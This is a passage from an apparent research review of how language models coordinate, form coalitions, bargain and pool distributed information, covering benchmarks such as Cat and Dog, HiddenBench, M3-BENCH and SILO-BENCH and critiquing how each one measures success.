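| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

The four self-play pairings average 4.5 points and the twelve cross-play pairings 2.9. Both are below the 5 points that a pair could have guaranteed itself. With so few games, the difference between 4.5 and 2.9 may be due to chance. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played Alice, it got exactly 5 with every partner, which is the score when Alice always removes the wall. When it played Bob, it averaged between 2 and 4 with each of the other three models.

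The gap between self-play and cross-play was clearer when the models wrote programs to play both roles. A program's Alice and Bob agree because one model wrote both, but each often fails when paired with the other role from a different program. Many programs matched the animals to the light settings by order. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which pairs "cat" with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". The alphabetical order of the animals also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

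The researchers also changed the game's wording but not its payoffs. In one version, Alice chose between a red and a blue light instead of between on and off. GPT models then removed the wall more often, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, removed it less often. Translating the game into German also changed the models' behaviour. These changes should not matter to a player who understands the game, because the new signals have no agreed meaning either.

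When Akata and colleagues relabelled the options in the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 played just as before. This is compatible with the Cat and Dog result. In the Battle of the Sexes, the payoffs give each player a preferred option, which the player can keep choosing whatever it is called. In Cat and Dog, the payoffs give no reason to prefer one signal to the other, so a model that persists in signalling can choose between them only by their labels.

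Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made it do worse. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the light on in every other case. It correctly inferred that a copy would think the same way, but it had no signal that distinguished the two animals. The Nash-baseline study always told models that their partners were copies, so it can't show whether this information helped or hurt.

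More powerful models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B found the best strategy in the original version, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't. Among the newest models, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased how often Claude Opus 5 removed the wall from 0% to 74%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose only from 6% to 11%. The same change lowered the average score of the smaller GPT-5 mini from 3.2 to 0.9 because it more often relied on a convention that didn't exist.

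Hayler and colleagues attribute these failures partly to weak reasoning about the partner's beliefs and partly to not noticing that no convention exists. The experiments can't separate the two. Some people would surely also turn on the light for the cat and hope their partner understood, and without human scores for Cat and Dog, it isn't clear that people would do better than the models.

Models did better in other coordination games. When two copies of a model played a similar game for ten rounds, they could see what a signal had meant in earlier rounds and build a convention from it. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points out of 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7, compared with 50 for playing safe every time. In a single game of Cat and Dog, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. Both models also did well in a game where two copies must take different roles to pass each other in a narrow tunnel. In another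 game, where one player gives a hint by showing a card, models did as well as people.

The researchers then added an instruction telling models to avoid any convention that could be replaced by an equally good one. With this instruction, every pairing in the table above scored exactly 5 in Cat and Dog. But in the ten-round game, it cut Grok 4.1 Fast's score from 95.8 to 50, because the model kept playing safe when it could have built a convention. The instruction suits Cat and Dog, but the models still couldn't tell when to stop following it.

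### What replicates

The clearest finding from more than one study is that models have trouble when several choices are equally good and only habit favors one of them. They choose as if others shared their habits, as in Cat and Dog and some of the Nottingham questions. Both old and new models do this, although Claude Opus 5 at high effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoid it when they play Alice in Cat and Dog.

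Difficulty taking different roles is less widespread. Small open-weight models often fail at it in a single round, and older models in groups all adjust at the same time. But the commercial models in the Nash-baseline study did well with one partner, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 got through the tunnel when they had several moves to coordinate.

The effect of group size is the least certain. Models do worse in larger groups in both studies that test group size, but people also do worse in the one study that includes them. Neither study tests a frontier model from 2026 with more than one partner.

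A general advantage for competition over coordination doesn't replicate. Most of the 2026 studies don't measure the two on a common scale, and Affonso's models are similar to one another in both competition and coordination. The older comparison by Akata and colleagues does find the same advantage as *WGSR-Bench*, but it counts defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma as success, and a simple prompt fixed much of GPT-4's trouble taking turns. These studies also suggest a reason to expect less trouble if a *WGSR-Bench* coalition question is about which of two tanks should move first, since one model is planning for both tanks and doesn't have to guess what the other will do.

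Matching choices and forming a coalition are different problems. Alice and Bob want exactly the same thing, and a single message saying that "on" means cat would solve their problem. Players who form a coalition can usually send such messages, but they have to decide whom to join and how to divide the gains. A, B and C could talk for hours about how to split their 100 without agreeing. A model might therefore fail at Cat and Dog but be good at finding a partner and making it an offer, or take turns flawlessly but never notice that a better partner is available. Researchers can only test these coalition skills by letting models choose their partners.

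## Direct tests of coalition formation

Several experiments let models choose their partners, their terms or both. The fullest test of partner choice is Guo and colleagues' quiz experiment, in which six agents sort themselves into groups.

### Six agents and a quiz

The agents were two copies each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each had a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, which the researchers estimated from 100 test questions per skill. A group S has the value

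$$v(S) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3} \max_{i \in S} c_{i,d} \;-\; 0.15\,|S|^{1.3}$$

where c is an agent's score on skill d. The first part treats a group as being as good at each skill as its best member. The second part is the cost of coordinating, which rises faster than the size of the group. It is 0.15 for one agent, 0.37 for two and 0.63 for three. The members share the value equally.

Guo and colleagues use a small example to show that a group can gain skills and still become less attractive to its members. Its three agents have scores for mathematics, facts and logic, in that order. Agent 1 is good at mathematics (0.68, 0.30, 0.40), agent 2 at facts (0.40, 0.65, 0.30) and agent 3 at logic (0.30, 0.40, 0.76). Agents 1 and 2 together have best scores of 0.68, 0.65 and 0.40, which average 0.58. Subtracting the cost of the coalition leaves 0.21, or 0.10 each. Adding agent 3 raises the average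 to 0.70, but subtracting the larger cost leaves only 0.07, or 0.02 each.

They don't give the value of working alone, but the formula does:

| Group | Average of best scores | Cost | Value | Share per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 alone | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 alone | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
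| 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Every agent gets more than twice as much alone as in any group, so the only Nash-stable grouping is the one in which nobody teams up.

By the game's own formula, the six agents in the experiment also do best alone, so none of them should join a coalition. Each gets between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.20 in a pair, and even less in a larger group. If a question needs only one skill, an agent still gets at least 0.40 alone and at most 0.22 in a pair.

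### What the prompts changed

The researchers ran 400 episodes with each of six methods. In each episode, the agents made one attempt to settle into groups for one question. The table shows how often the agents reached a grouping that counted as Nash-stable, how often the groups answered the question correctly, and how often an agent gave the same preference when asked again.

| Method | Stable | Correct answers | Same preference again |
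|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | 58% | n/a |
| Standard prompt | 41.8% | 72% | 64% |
| Greedy rule | 52.1% | 69% | 71% |
| Chain-of-thought | 58.4% | 75% | 74% |
| Chain-of-thought with voting | 62.7% | 77% | 79% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 81% | 86% |

Under the greedy rule, each agent joins whichever group offers it the largest share at that moment. With chain-of-thought, the model reasons step by step, and the voting version takes the most common answer from several attempts. Coalition-of-Thought is the researchers' own five-step prompt, in which the model assesses skills, gaps and overlaps, likely performance and coordination overhead before stating a preference.

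With the standard prompt, the models reached a stable grouping less often than the greedy rule did, and only 13.5 percentage points more often than random grouping. But a grouping fails if even one agent wants to move, so a small change in how often each agent is content has a large effect on the rate of stable groupings. If the six agents' answers were independent, each agent would be content 81% of the time under random grouping, 86% at the models' rate of 41.8%, and 95% at a rate of 73.2%.

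This also helps explain why the models did worse in larger games. With the structured prompt, the share of stable groupings fell from 82.3% with four agents to 64.8% with eight and 57.2% with ten. If each agent were independently content 95% of the time in games of every size, the rates would be about 81%, 66% and 60%. The models may therefore have been no worse at judging groups in larger games, and produced fewer stable groupings only because there were more agents to satisfy.

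### Whether stable groupings were good ones

Guo and colleagues checked stability by asking each agent whether it would rather leave its group to join another or work alone. They didn't check the answers against the value formula, and doing so would have changed the result. Of the 203 ways to group the six agents, only the one in which every agent works alone is stable under the formula.

With the structured prompt, the agents formed 2.8 groups on average. At most about 36% of episodes could therefore have ended with all six agents alone, even if all the rest ended with the six in one group. So at least about half of the groupings that counted as stable contained a group whose members should all have wanted to leave.

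This may be due to the prompt rather than the models. The prompt included an instruction to consider the cost of coordinating but didn't give its size. Guo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's choices become unreliable when two groups' shares differ by less than 0.15, and Llama 3's when they differ by less than 0.22. Working alone beats any pair by more than 0.3, which is above both thresholds, so the agents would probably have split up if they had known the costs.

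One agent's reasoning shows that a model can make a sensible choice without a sound calculation. The agent was in a pair and considered joining a group of three. It estimated performance at 0.42 for the pair and 0.51 for the resulting group of four, and costs at 0.44 and 0.64. It then calculated its share as 0.14 in the pair and 0.13 in the larger group, and stayed. These shares match 0.42 divided by three and 0.51 divided by four, so the agent seems to have ignored the costs and counted three members in the pair. Subtracting the costs would have made both values negative, but staying would still have been the better option.

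Another reason stability is a poor measure of success is that an agent that always answers "stay" is perfectly stable, however bad its group. Guo and colleagues accept that agents who consistently prefer worse groups still help produce stable outcomes. Across the five methods that involve preferences, the rate of repeated answers predicts the rate of stable groupings almost perfectly.

The share of correct answers is a better measure, and it rose from 72% with the standard prompt to 81% with the structured one. More stable teams weren't always more accurate. When all six agents were Claude 3, 81.2% of groupings were stable and 74% of answers were correct, while the mixed teams were less stable but more accurate. The researchers don't compare these teams with one model answering every question alone, so the gain from forming groups is unknown.

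The experiment also leaves out much of what makes coalitions hard to form. An agent can join a group without its members' consent, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone, and the equal split leaves no terms to negotiate.

### What the rise says about a deficit

The structured prompt raised the rate of stable groupings by 31.4 points without any change to the models, so most of the failures with the standard prompt can't be due to a fixed inability. Most of the gain, 20.9 points, came from chain-of-thought with voting, which contains no advice about coalitions.

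The other 10.5 points are harder to interpret. The structured prompt supplies questions that we might expect a good collaborator to think of, such as what a new partner would add. Removing the step about gaps and overlaps lowered the rate by 7.8 points, the most of any step. Removing the step about costs lowered it by only 2.4 points, although costs determine the game's outcome. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reasoning already contained in the prompt.

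The gain was also fragile. The main experiment used a temperature of 0, which makes a model's replies least random. At a temperature of 1, the structured prompt produced stable groupings only 41.5% of the time, about the same as the standard prompt at 0.

All three models date from early 2024, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Guo and colleagues expect newer models to be more consistent and so to reach stable groupings more often, which is plausible. In groups made up of a single model, Claude 3 (81.2%) and GPT-4 (78.5%) were more stable than Llama 3 (62.3%). But consistency is weak evidence of whether a model will make good offers or keep its agreements, and Affonso found that newer models had become more cooperative in some families and less cooperative in others.

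*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis that Yiu supervised, also has a section on coalition formation among language models. That section most likely describes the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

### Votes and side payments

Newer models have played games in which players can build a majority and pay for support. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 50 people on 24 games. In two of the games, players can form voting blocs.

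In the committee game, seven members choose between two policies by majority vote. Each member has its own preferences and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. If all seven followed their signals, the majority would be right about 87% of the time. But each member also has 5 points and can offer payments that depend on how others vote, so a member who wants the other policy can try to buy the votes it lacks.

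This is much closer to coalition formation than a question about two tanks, but the scoring doesn't reward success at it. The behaviour score is the average of four measures:

- how often the member votes in line with its signal
- how good the chosen policy is
- whether the policy favours someone who paid for votes, which lowers the score
- how large the voting blocs are.

The scoring leaves out the member's own payoff, although the prompt tells each model to maximise it. Suppose a member gains 6 points if its policy wins and pays three others 1 point each for their votes. It has built a winning coalition and come out 3 points ahead, but it loses marks because the policy favours a member who paid.

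In the other game, five players vote on a minimum contribution to a shared pot and on how harsh punishments will be, then decide how much to pay in. One of the five measures is coalition stability. The other four reward paying in, obeying the rule, choosing a good rule and rarely punishing, so a generous player could score well with little understanding of coalitions.

The main results table shows three of the six games at each level of the benchmark, and neither voting game is among them. The averages for whole levels do include them. These are the behaviour scores out of 100:

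| Level | Average of 11 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| One-round games for two | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Repeated games for two | 85.5 | 82.2 |
| Group games, including voting on rules | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| Games with hidden information, including the committee | 79.5 | 80.7 |

The models' lead over people is about the same in group games as in two-player games. The models fall behind only when information is hidden. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern *WGSR-Bench* reported. However, the hidden-information level also includes poker, an auction and Werewolf, a game of secret roles, so the committee game may have little to do with the drop. The human scores may also understate how well people can play, because participants were paid by the hour and had less reason to play for points.

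Xie and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the players' stated reasons and their messages. In the games with hidden information, GPT-5 pro scored 92.0 for its reasons but 66.8 for its messages. People scored 77.5 and 84.7. The other models built for long reasoning had a gap similar to GPT-5 pro's. A model like this might work out which coalition it wants and then fail to persuade anyone to join. Claude Opus 4.5 gave itself the highest score for messages in these games, 86.8, though the researchers found no significant evidence that it favoured models from its own family.

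### Three traders

Bargaining among three players tests whether models can find terms that benefit others as well as themselves. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour.

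Suppose one player values blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, and both value green chips at $0.50. If the first trades a blue chip for one of the second's green chips, the first gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40. Neither knows how much the other values blue chips, so they have to find such trades by making offers and seeing who accepts. Each player makes three offers to the other two, and if both accept an offer, one is chosen at random to make the trade.

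The researchers recruited 216 people, paid them according to their gains, and then had models play from the same starting positions. In the three-colour version, models captured 62% of the best possible total gain and people 59%. The best total assumes a planner who knows everyone's values, so no group could expect to reach it. A program written for this game, which updated its estimates about the other players after each reply, captured 74–80% across the versions. Of the two language models, GPT-4o did about as well as people and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

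GPT-4o and people reached similar totals by playing differently. GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave the other copies a large part of the gain, and they usually accepted. People made offers that looked fairer, but other people rejected them more often. Qian and colleagues conclude that equal results can hide important differences in how agents behave.

These results are evidence that GPT-4o, at least, has no general inability to find terms that suit several parties. They don't show how the models would do with different partners, because people played only with people and models only with models. Generous offers produce many trades when everyone makes them, but a tougher opponent could take advantage of them. Each trade is also between two players who can't join forces to exclude the third, so the game doesn't test whether models can form coalitions.

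Two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not reliably propose valid trades. As in the MindGames competition, a model can fail at this kind of game before its judgement about partners is tested.

### A simulated government

Real coalition talks cover many issues at once. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated the talks that followed the 2019 Flemish election and compared the outcome with the real agreement. The researchers trained three versions of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to argue for N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld, and gave each access to its party's manifesto. The N-VA version also acted as the broker who drafts the agreement. The models negotiated 22 policy areas over four rounds, and the researchers ran the simulation three times.

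On average, 9.9% of the simulated provisions matched the real agreement fully and 35.9% matched it partly. The other 54.2% had no counterpart in it, often because they included a made-up budget, deadline or institution. Compromises that combined several parties' positions were at least as realistic as promises taken unchanged from one manifesto. They matched at least partly 58.9% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the unchanged promises.

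Several things make the 45.8% hard to interpret. Another language model did the grading, and the researchers leave checking its labels against human experts to future work. They graded what the simulation produced but didn't measure how much of the real agreement it missed. They also report no score for a single model that merges the three manifestos without negotiation. Gemma 3 came out years after the agreement, so its training data may have included the text.

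The simulation also gave N-VA 40.0% of the influence over the final text, CD&V 31.8% and Open Vld 28.2%. Van Mulders and colleagues compare this with the parties' shares of the coalition's seats, which were 50.0%, 27.1% and 22.9%. Another reasonable standard is the Shapley value, which would give each party a third if no other partners were available. The parties held 35, 19 and 16 of the parliament's 124 seats, and a majority takes 63, so no two of them could govern without the third. The simulated shares fall between the two standards, and neither standard shows whether the models bargained well or badly.

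The researchers chose the three partners in advance, and no party could threaten to govern with someone else. In the game with A, B and C, such threats prevent a settlement. The simulation therefore tests how models negotiate terms within a coalition but not how they form one.

### Following alliances in Diplomacy

A player has to notice a coalition before trying to break it up. In *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether programs can tell from two players' messages that they have agreed on a move in Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players compete for territory and negotiate in private, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

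The researchers hand-labelled five online games between people. Each case was a unit that two players might have discussed in one round, and 444 of the 16,962 cases involved an agreement. GPT-4o found 47% of the agreements in the test set, but only 26% of the agreements it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two percentages, was 0.34 out of 1. Reporting an agreement in every case would score about 0.05.

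A hybrid method reached 0.55. It used GPT-4o to pick out the places the players mentioned, and a smaller model trained on Diplomacy to estimate how the conversation had changed their plans. The improvement came almost entirely from fewer false alarms, and the hybrid still found only 48% of the agreements. Part of GPT-4o's difficulty may therefore be a lack of knowledge about Diplomacy. Without scores for people reading the same messages, we can't tell how hard the task is.

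Detecting an agreement is also different from predicting whether players will keep it. Players kept about 76% of the agreements that the hybrid method found in the larger set of games. To predict which ones, Kulkarni and colleagues combined the value of an agreement to each player with an estimate of whether the partner would go along. Their method ranked the agreed moves first in 74% of cases where players kept the agreement and in 26% of cases where they broke it. But specialised Diplomacy models supplied these estimates, so the result provides little evidence about general language models.

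All of this concerns reading other people's alliances. Kulkarni and colleagues also cite an analysis of CICERO, a Meta program that negotiates and plays Diplomacy with people. According to the analysis, CICERO was strong at strategy but less persuasive than human players. As in M3-BENCH, the weakness was in winning others over rather than in deciding what to do.

### The missing comparison

Testing the conclusion in *WGSR-Bench* requires comparing a coalition game with a matched non-cooperative game, which most of these studies don't do. Guo et al., Qian et al., Van Mulders et al. and Kulkarni et al. don't include a matched non-cooperative game. M3-BENCH includes non-cooperative games and scores every game from 0 to 100. But its games differ in length, payoffs, number of players and measures, so a score of 80 in the committee game doesn't represent the same level of skill as an 80 in the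 Prisoner's Dilemma.

One pair of conditions in M3-BENCH comes close to what is needed. In its ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, as in the MindGames competition, each player earns 3 if both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. In the other version, both players first put down a deposit of 2, and a player who defects alone forfeits it to the other. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3, the same as cooperating. The benchmark measures how much the deposit changes the rate of cooperation. The deposit makes promises partly enforceable and leaves the rest of the game the same. However, the game has only two players, so nobody chooses a partner.

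Researchers could do the same with A, B and C. In one version, the program would pay out any split that a pair agrees on. In the other, one member would receive all the money and then decide whether to pay its partner. If models trailed people by more in the first version than in the second, that would be direct evidence of a weakness specific to coalitions.

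## The same task done alone and done together

Two different games always differ in more than one way, however carefully researchers match them. Another method is to keep the task the same and change only the number of players. One model first does the task alone, with all the information and control, as a baseline. Researchers then divide the information among several agents, usually copies of the same model, and let them talk. If the model succeeds alone but the team fails, a lack of individual skill can't explain the failure.

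This design settles premise 3, that the tasks with low scores require collaborative reasoning and the comparison tasks don't. The divided task requires it because no agent has enough information to answer alone, and the undivided task requires none. The design also rules out one rival explanation under premise 4, but it leaves others, since conversation adds difficulties that have little to do with collaboration.

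A single model answers the coalition questions in *WGSR-Bench*, so dividing the work can't explain the low scores. Comparing how models do on the same task alone and together can show whether they have the kind of weakness that *WGSR-Bench* infers.

### Facts scattered across a group

Since the 1980s, psychologists have used "hidden profile" tasks to study groups. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that are each known to a single member. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts this method for language models in HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks.

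In one task, four village leaders have to choose where to evacuate. They can cross a bridge to West City, take a tunnel to East Town, or go up North Hill by road or on foot. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, that the school on North Hill lacks privacy, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to it. North Hill looks like the worst choice. But each leader also knows one thing that the others don't:

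- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire blocks the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill. None of the four facts means much alone. The leader who knows about the dam doesn't know how high the river is, and may not think the dam worth mentioning.

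The agents vote, discuss the choice and vote again. Nobody tells them that their information differs. The table shows the share of agents who chose the right option.

| Who took part | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, the same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
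| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2–21.7% | 30.1% (average) | 80.7% (average) |

Groups could fail either because members don't share their facts or because they can't combine them. To find out which, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could combine the facts but had not shared them. Instructing them to share all information was less effective than forcing them to, and raised GPT-4.1's score only to 46.7% on the three tasks in the table.

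Agents also had instructions to keep each reply to one or two sentences. This made the task harder but not impossible. Each leader has eight facts, so an agent that mentioned one per message could cover all eight in the 15 rounds GPT-4.1 had. Weaker groups tended to agree on the obvious option before the unshared facts came up.

The solo scores may be slightly inflated. GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those on which it scored at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with one agent's share. They applied this filter before any discussion, so they didn't select tasks on which groups fail, and the filter could not produce a 50-point gap.

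Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar experiment with newer models. Groups of four Claude agents chose between two options in decisions about hiring, investment or property. In 400 discussions per model, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5. Groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Four agents choosing at random would produce a majority for the better option 31% of the time, so some of these groups did worse than chance.

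*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models and scored each one only on tasks it could solve alone. In one set of tasks, a teammate has the deciding fact but doesn't realise it matters, and the model has to draw it out. Five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tasks on average, while seven open-weight models passed 30%. Gemini 4 Argon passed 94% and gpt-oss-120b passed 9%.

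In HiddenBench, by contrast, stronger reasoning alone didn't reliably improve group performance, and versions of GPT-5 did little better than GPT-4.1 mini. Part of the improvement since then may come from the format. The model in Wu and colleagues' test has to keep asking until a scripted teammate reveals the fact, whereas a HiddenBench group depends on all four agents speaking up. Still, the strongest models of late 2026 clearly can seek information they lack. The models that failed had usually overlooked the problem, and they wrote something showing that they recognised it in at most a fifth of the failures.

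### Two halves of a maze

The main experiment in *The Collaboration Gap* is not designed to mislead the group, as hidden-profile tasks are. The researchers gave 32 models a six-by-six maze drawn in text symbols. In the paired version, two copies of a model each got a map with about half the cells masked, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The copies had up to 50 turns to find a route and had to agree on each move.

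The score is the share of the shortest route that the pair covered. If the shortest route takes eight steps and the pair stops two steps from the goal, it scores 0.75.

Half the models were nearly perfect when they worked alone with the full map. The researchers also gave both partial maps to a single model, which made a significant difference for only about a third of the models. But nearly all the models did worse when they worked with a copy of themselves. Pairs of GPT-4.1 averaged 0.55 and pairs of GPT-4.1 mini 0.39. Pairs of o3 reached 0.88, and GPT-5 did almost as well in pairs as it did alone. Its few failures were due to the program that extracted the route from the conversation.

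In one exchange, two copies of Grok 3 used different coordinate conventions without noticing. Both referred to the cell (1, 2), but one meant row 1, column 2 and the other meant column 1, row 2. The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) are the same cells under either convention, so they didn't reveal the mismatch. As in Cat and Dog, the two conventions were equally good and each player assumed its own, but here the players could talk, and one sentence would have cleared up the confusion. The first copy also described a masked cell as clear, a mistake that a model could make alone.

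Scores also depended on which model spoke first. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 started and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In the sample conversations, o3 opened by listing every cell with its coordinates and asking about the ones it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini opened by suggesting a move to the right, and o3 then copied this style and planned only a step or two ahead.

The researchers then let o3 write the opening message before a copy of the weaker model took its place. This raised the weaker pair's score substantially, although o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't have given away the route. The weaker models could follow a shared description of the maze but rarely set one up themselves. Setting one up is part of collaborative reasoning, so this failure is better evidence of a deficit than the score alone.

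### The collaboration tax

Mazes could be unusually awkward to discuss, so Sun and colleagues tested 11 models on 32 tasks, including mazes, questions about family trees, and scheduling problems in which each agent knows when half the participants are free. Pairs lost 28% of the solo score on average, and the weakest models lost about half. Every model lost most on spatial tasks and least on puzzles about satisfying a list of constraints.

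The paper defines this loss, which it calls the collaboration tax, in the language of coalition games. Suppose v({1}) and v({2}) are the scores of two models that each work alone with all the information, and v({1,2}) is their score as a pair with divided information. The game is max-superadditive if the pair does at least as well as its better member:

$$v(\{1,2\}) \ge \max\big(v(\{1\}),\, v(\{2\})\big)$$

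The tax is the stronger model's individual value minus the pair's score. The paper gives individual values of 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.352 for GPT-4.1 nano. The pair scored 0.706 when GPT-5 started, so the tax is 0.932 − 0.706 = 0.226. The paper calls the individual values solo scores in one place and averages for two copies of the model in another. Either way, the pair did worse than GPT-5 alone, because GPT-5 did at least as well alone as with a copy of itself.

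GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano together scored 0.756 when GPT-4.1 nano started, slightly more than when GPT-5 started. In the two other pairings of a strong model with GPT-4.1 nano, the order changed the score by at most 0.01. Starting with the stronger model may therefore matter less outside mazes, or for these particular models.

The vocabulary of coalition games can mislead here because v({1}) normally means what player 1 would get by leaving the coalition, whereas in this game it is GPT-5's score when given all the information. If GPT-5 left its partner, it would have only its own half of the information, which isn't enough to solve the task. A positive tax means that one model with all the information would do better than the pair, which is useful for deciding how to build a system. It doesn't show that either member has a reason to leave, and neither do the paper's Shapley values, which are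 based on the same numbers.

The negotiation tasks in Wu and colleagues' benchmark have a solo baseline and are closer to coalition bargaining. Two agents divide supplies such as food, water and firewood, and the model is told to find the split with the highest combined value for both sides. When the five flagship models could see what both sides needed, they found the best split every time. When they had to learn those needs from an ordinary teammate, they found the best split in 84% of runs. With a teammate who applied pressure and threatened to walk away, they met all the criteria in only 14% of runs, but their deals were still worth 95% of the best joint total on average. The models can thus calculate the best split and usually negotiate good terms, although they often accept slightly worse ones. Because the game has two sides and no rival partners, it tests how models negotiate the terms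 of a coalition but not how they choose its members.

### When the trouble is in combining the pieces

HiddenBench suggests that agents combine facts well once they have them. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It divides the data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents, who decide for themselves what to send each other. In the easiest problems, such as finding the largest number across all the lists, one agent can collect everyone's results. In the hardest, such as sorting all the numbers, every agent may need to hear from every other.

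The researchers measure the cost of dividing a problem among k agents as

$$\text{cost} = 1 - \frac{\text{success rate with } k \text{ agents}}{\text{success rate of one agent}}$$

With two agents, gpt-oss-120b lost 15–49% of its solo performance, depending on the kind of problem. With 50 agents, it lost 80–100% on the two harder kinds. The total data grows with the number of agents, so the larger comparisons are fair only if the solo model was given equally large inputs.

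Liu and colleagues find that agents exchange information actively and choose sensible patterns for doing so. They think the failure occurs in the last step, when agents have to turn what they received into an answer. Their main evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.1 got a partial score of 88.0% on the easiest problems but a success rate of only 62.0%. They attribute the 26-point gap to agents that had nearly everything they needed but still got the answer wrong.

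That interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. On these problems, the partial score counts agents whose answers are close to the right one, while success requires the exact answer. Suppose ten agents are counting how often a word appears in their combined texts. An agent that never received one colleague's count could be close, and so could an agent that received every count but added them up wrongly. Only the second made an ordinary reasoning error. On the hardest problems with at least 50 agents, the success rate was zero and the partial score was 8–16%, which gives little reason to think the agents had the information they needed.

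Both conclusions may be right about their own tasks. The prompts in *SILO-BENCH* describe how each problem is structured, so agents have good reason to exchange data, but the computation that follows can be long, especially when it involves lists from dozens of agents. In HiddenBench, the reasoning takes a few steps, but the agents don't know there is anything to exchange. Agents seem to fail to share information when they have no reason to suspect that others know more, and to fail to combine it when doing so takes a lot of work.

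An older test, CoordinationQA, which Agashe and colleagues published in 2025, was designed to separate such causes with multiple-choice questions about moments in cooperative games. Each question is about the setting, what the partner knows or intends, or what the two players should do next. Models of the GPT-4 generation had the most room for improvement in reasoning about the partner and planning jointly. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old and one model answered each question alone, so the test couldn't show what happens when a partner replies. Newer studies look for the same distinctions in live conversations, where a model may understand its partner and still not act on that understanding.

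*AgentWorld* (2026) measures how much of a team's activity contributes to the result. Its agents act in turns and communicate by chat. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four models tested, completed 52.0% of the main tasks and 24.0% of a harder set. Across models, success rates were 50–100% in survival tasks, 8–46% in trading and 0–50% in tasks that require close coordination.

*AgentWorld* also reports that less than a third of all actions contributed causally to success, even for the best model. That average, 0.320, counts every failed task as zero, so much of the apparent waste is the failure rate counted a second time. Dividing the average by the success rate of 0.52 shows that roughly 62% of actions contributed in the tasks that Gemini 3 Flash teams completed. The same calculation gives 47% on the harder set. Unless one model also attempts the same tasks with all the information and control,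 these figures don't show how much of the failure is due to working together.

### How much of the gap is collaboration

A gap between solo and team scores includes the effect of everything that changes when researchers divide a task. Besides reasoning about a partner, agents have to put what they see into words, follow a growing conversation, and complete more steps without a mistake. If 2% of messages introduce an error that nobody catches, an 18-message conversation goes wrong 30% of the time, close to the average loss Sun and colleagues measured. The gap is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the collaborative deficit.

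Giving one model the separate pieces lowers that limit, because it splits the gap into two parts:

$$s_{\text{whole}} - s_{\text{team}} = (s_{\text{whole}} - s_{\text{pieces}}) + (s_{\text{pieces}} - s_{\text{team}})$$

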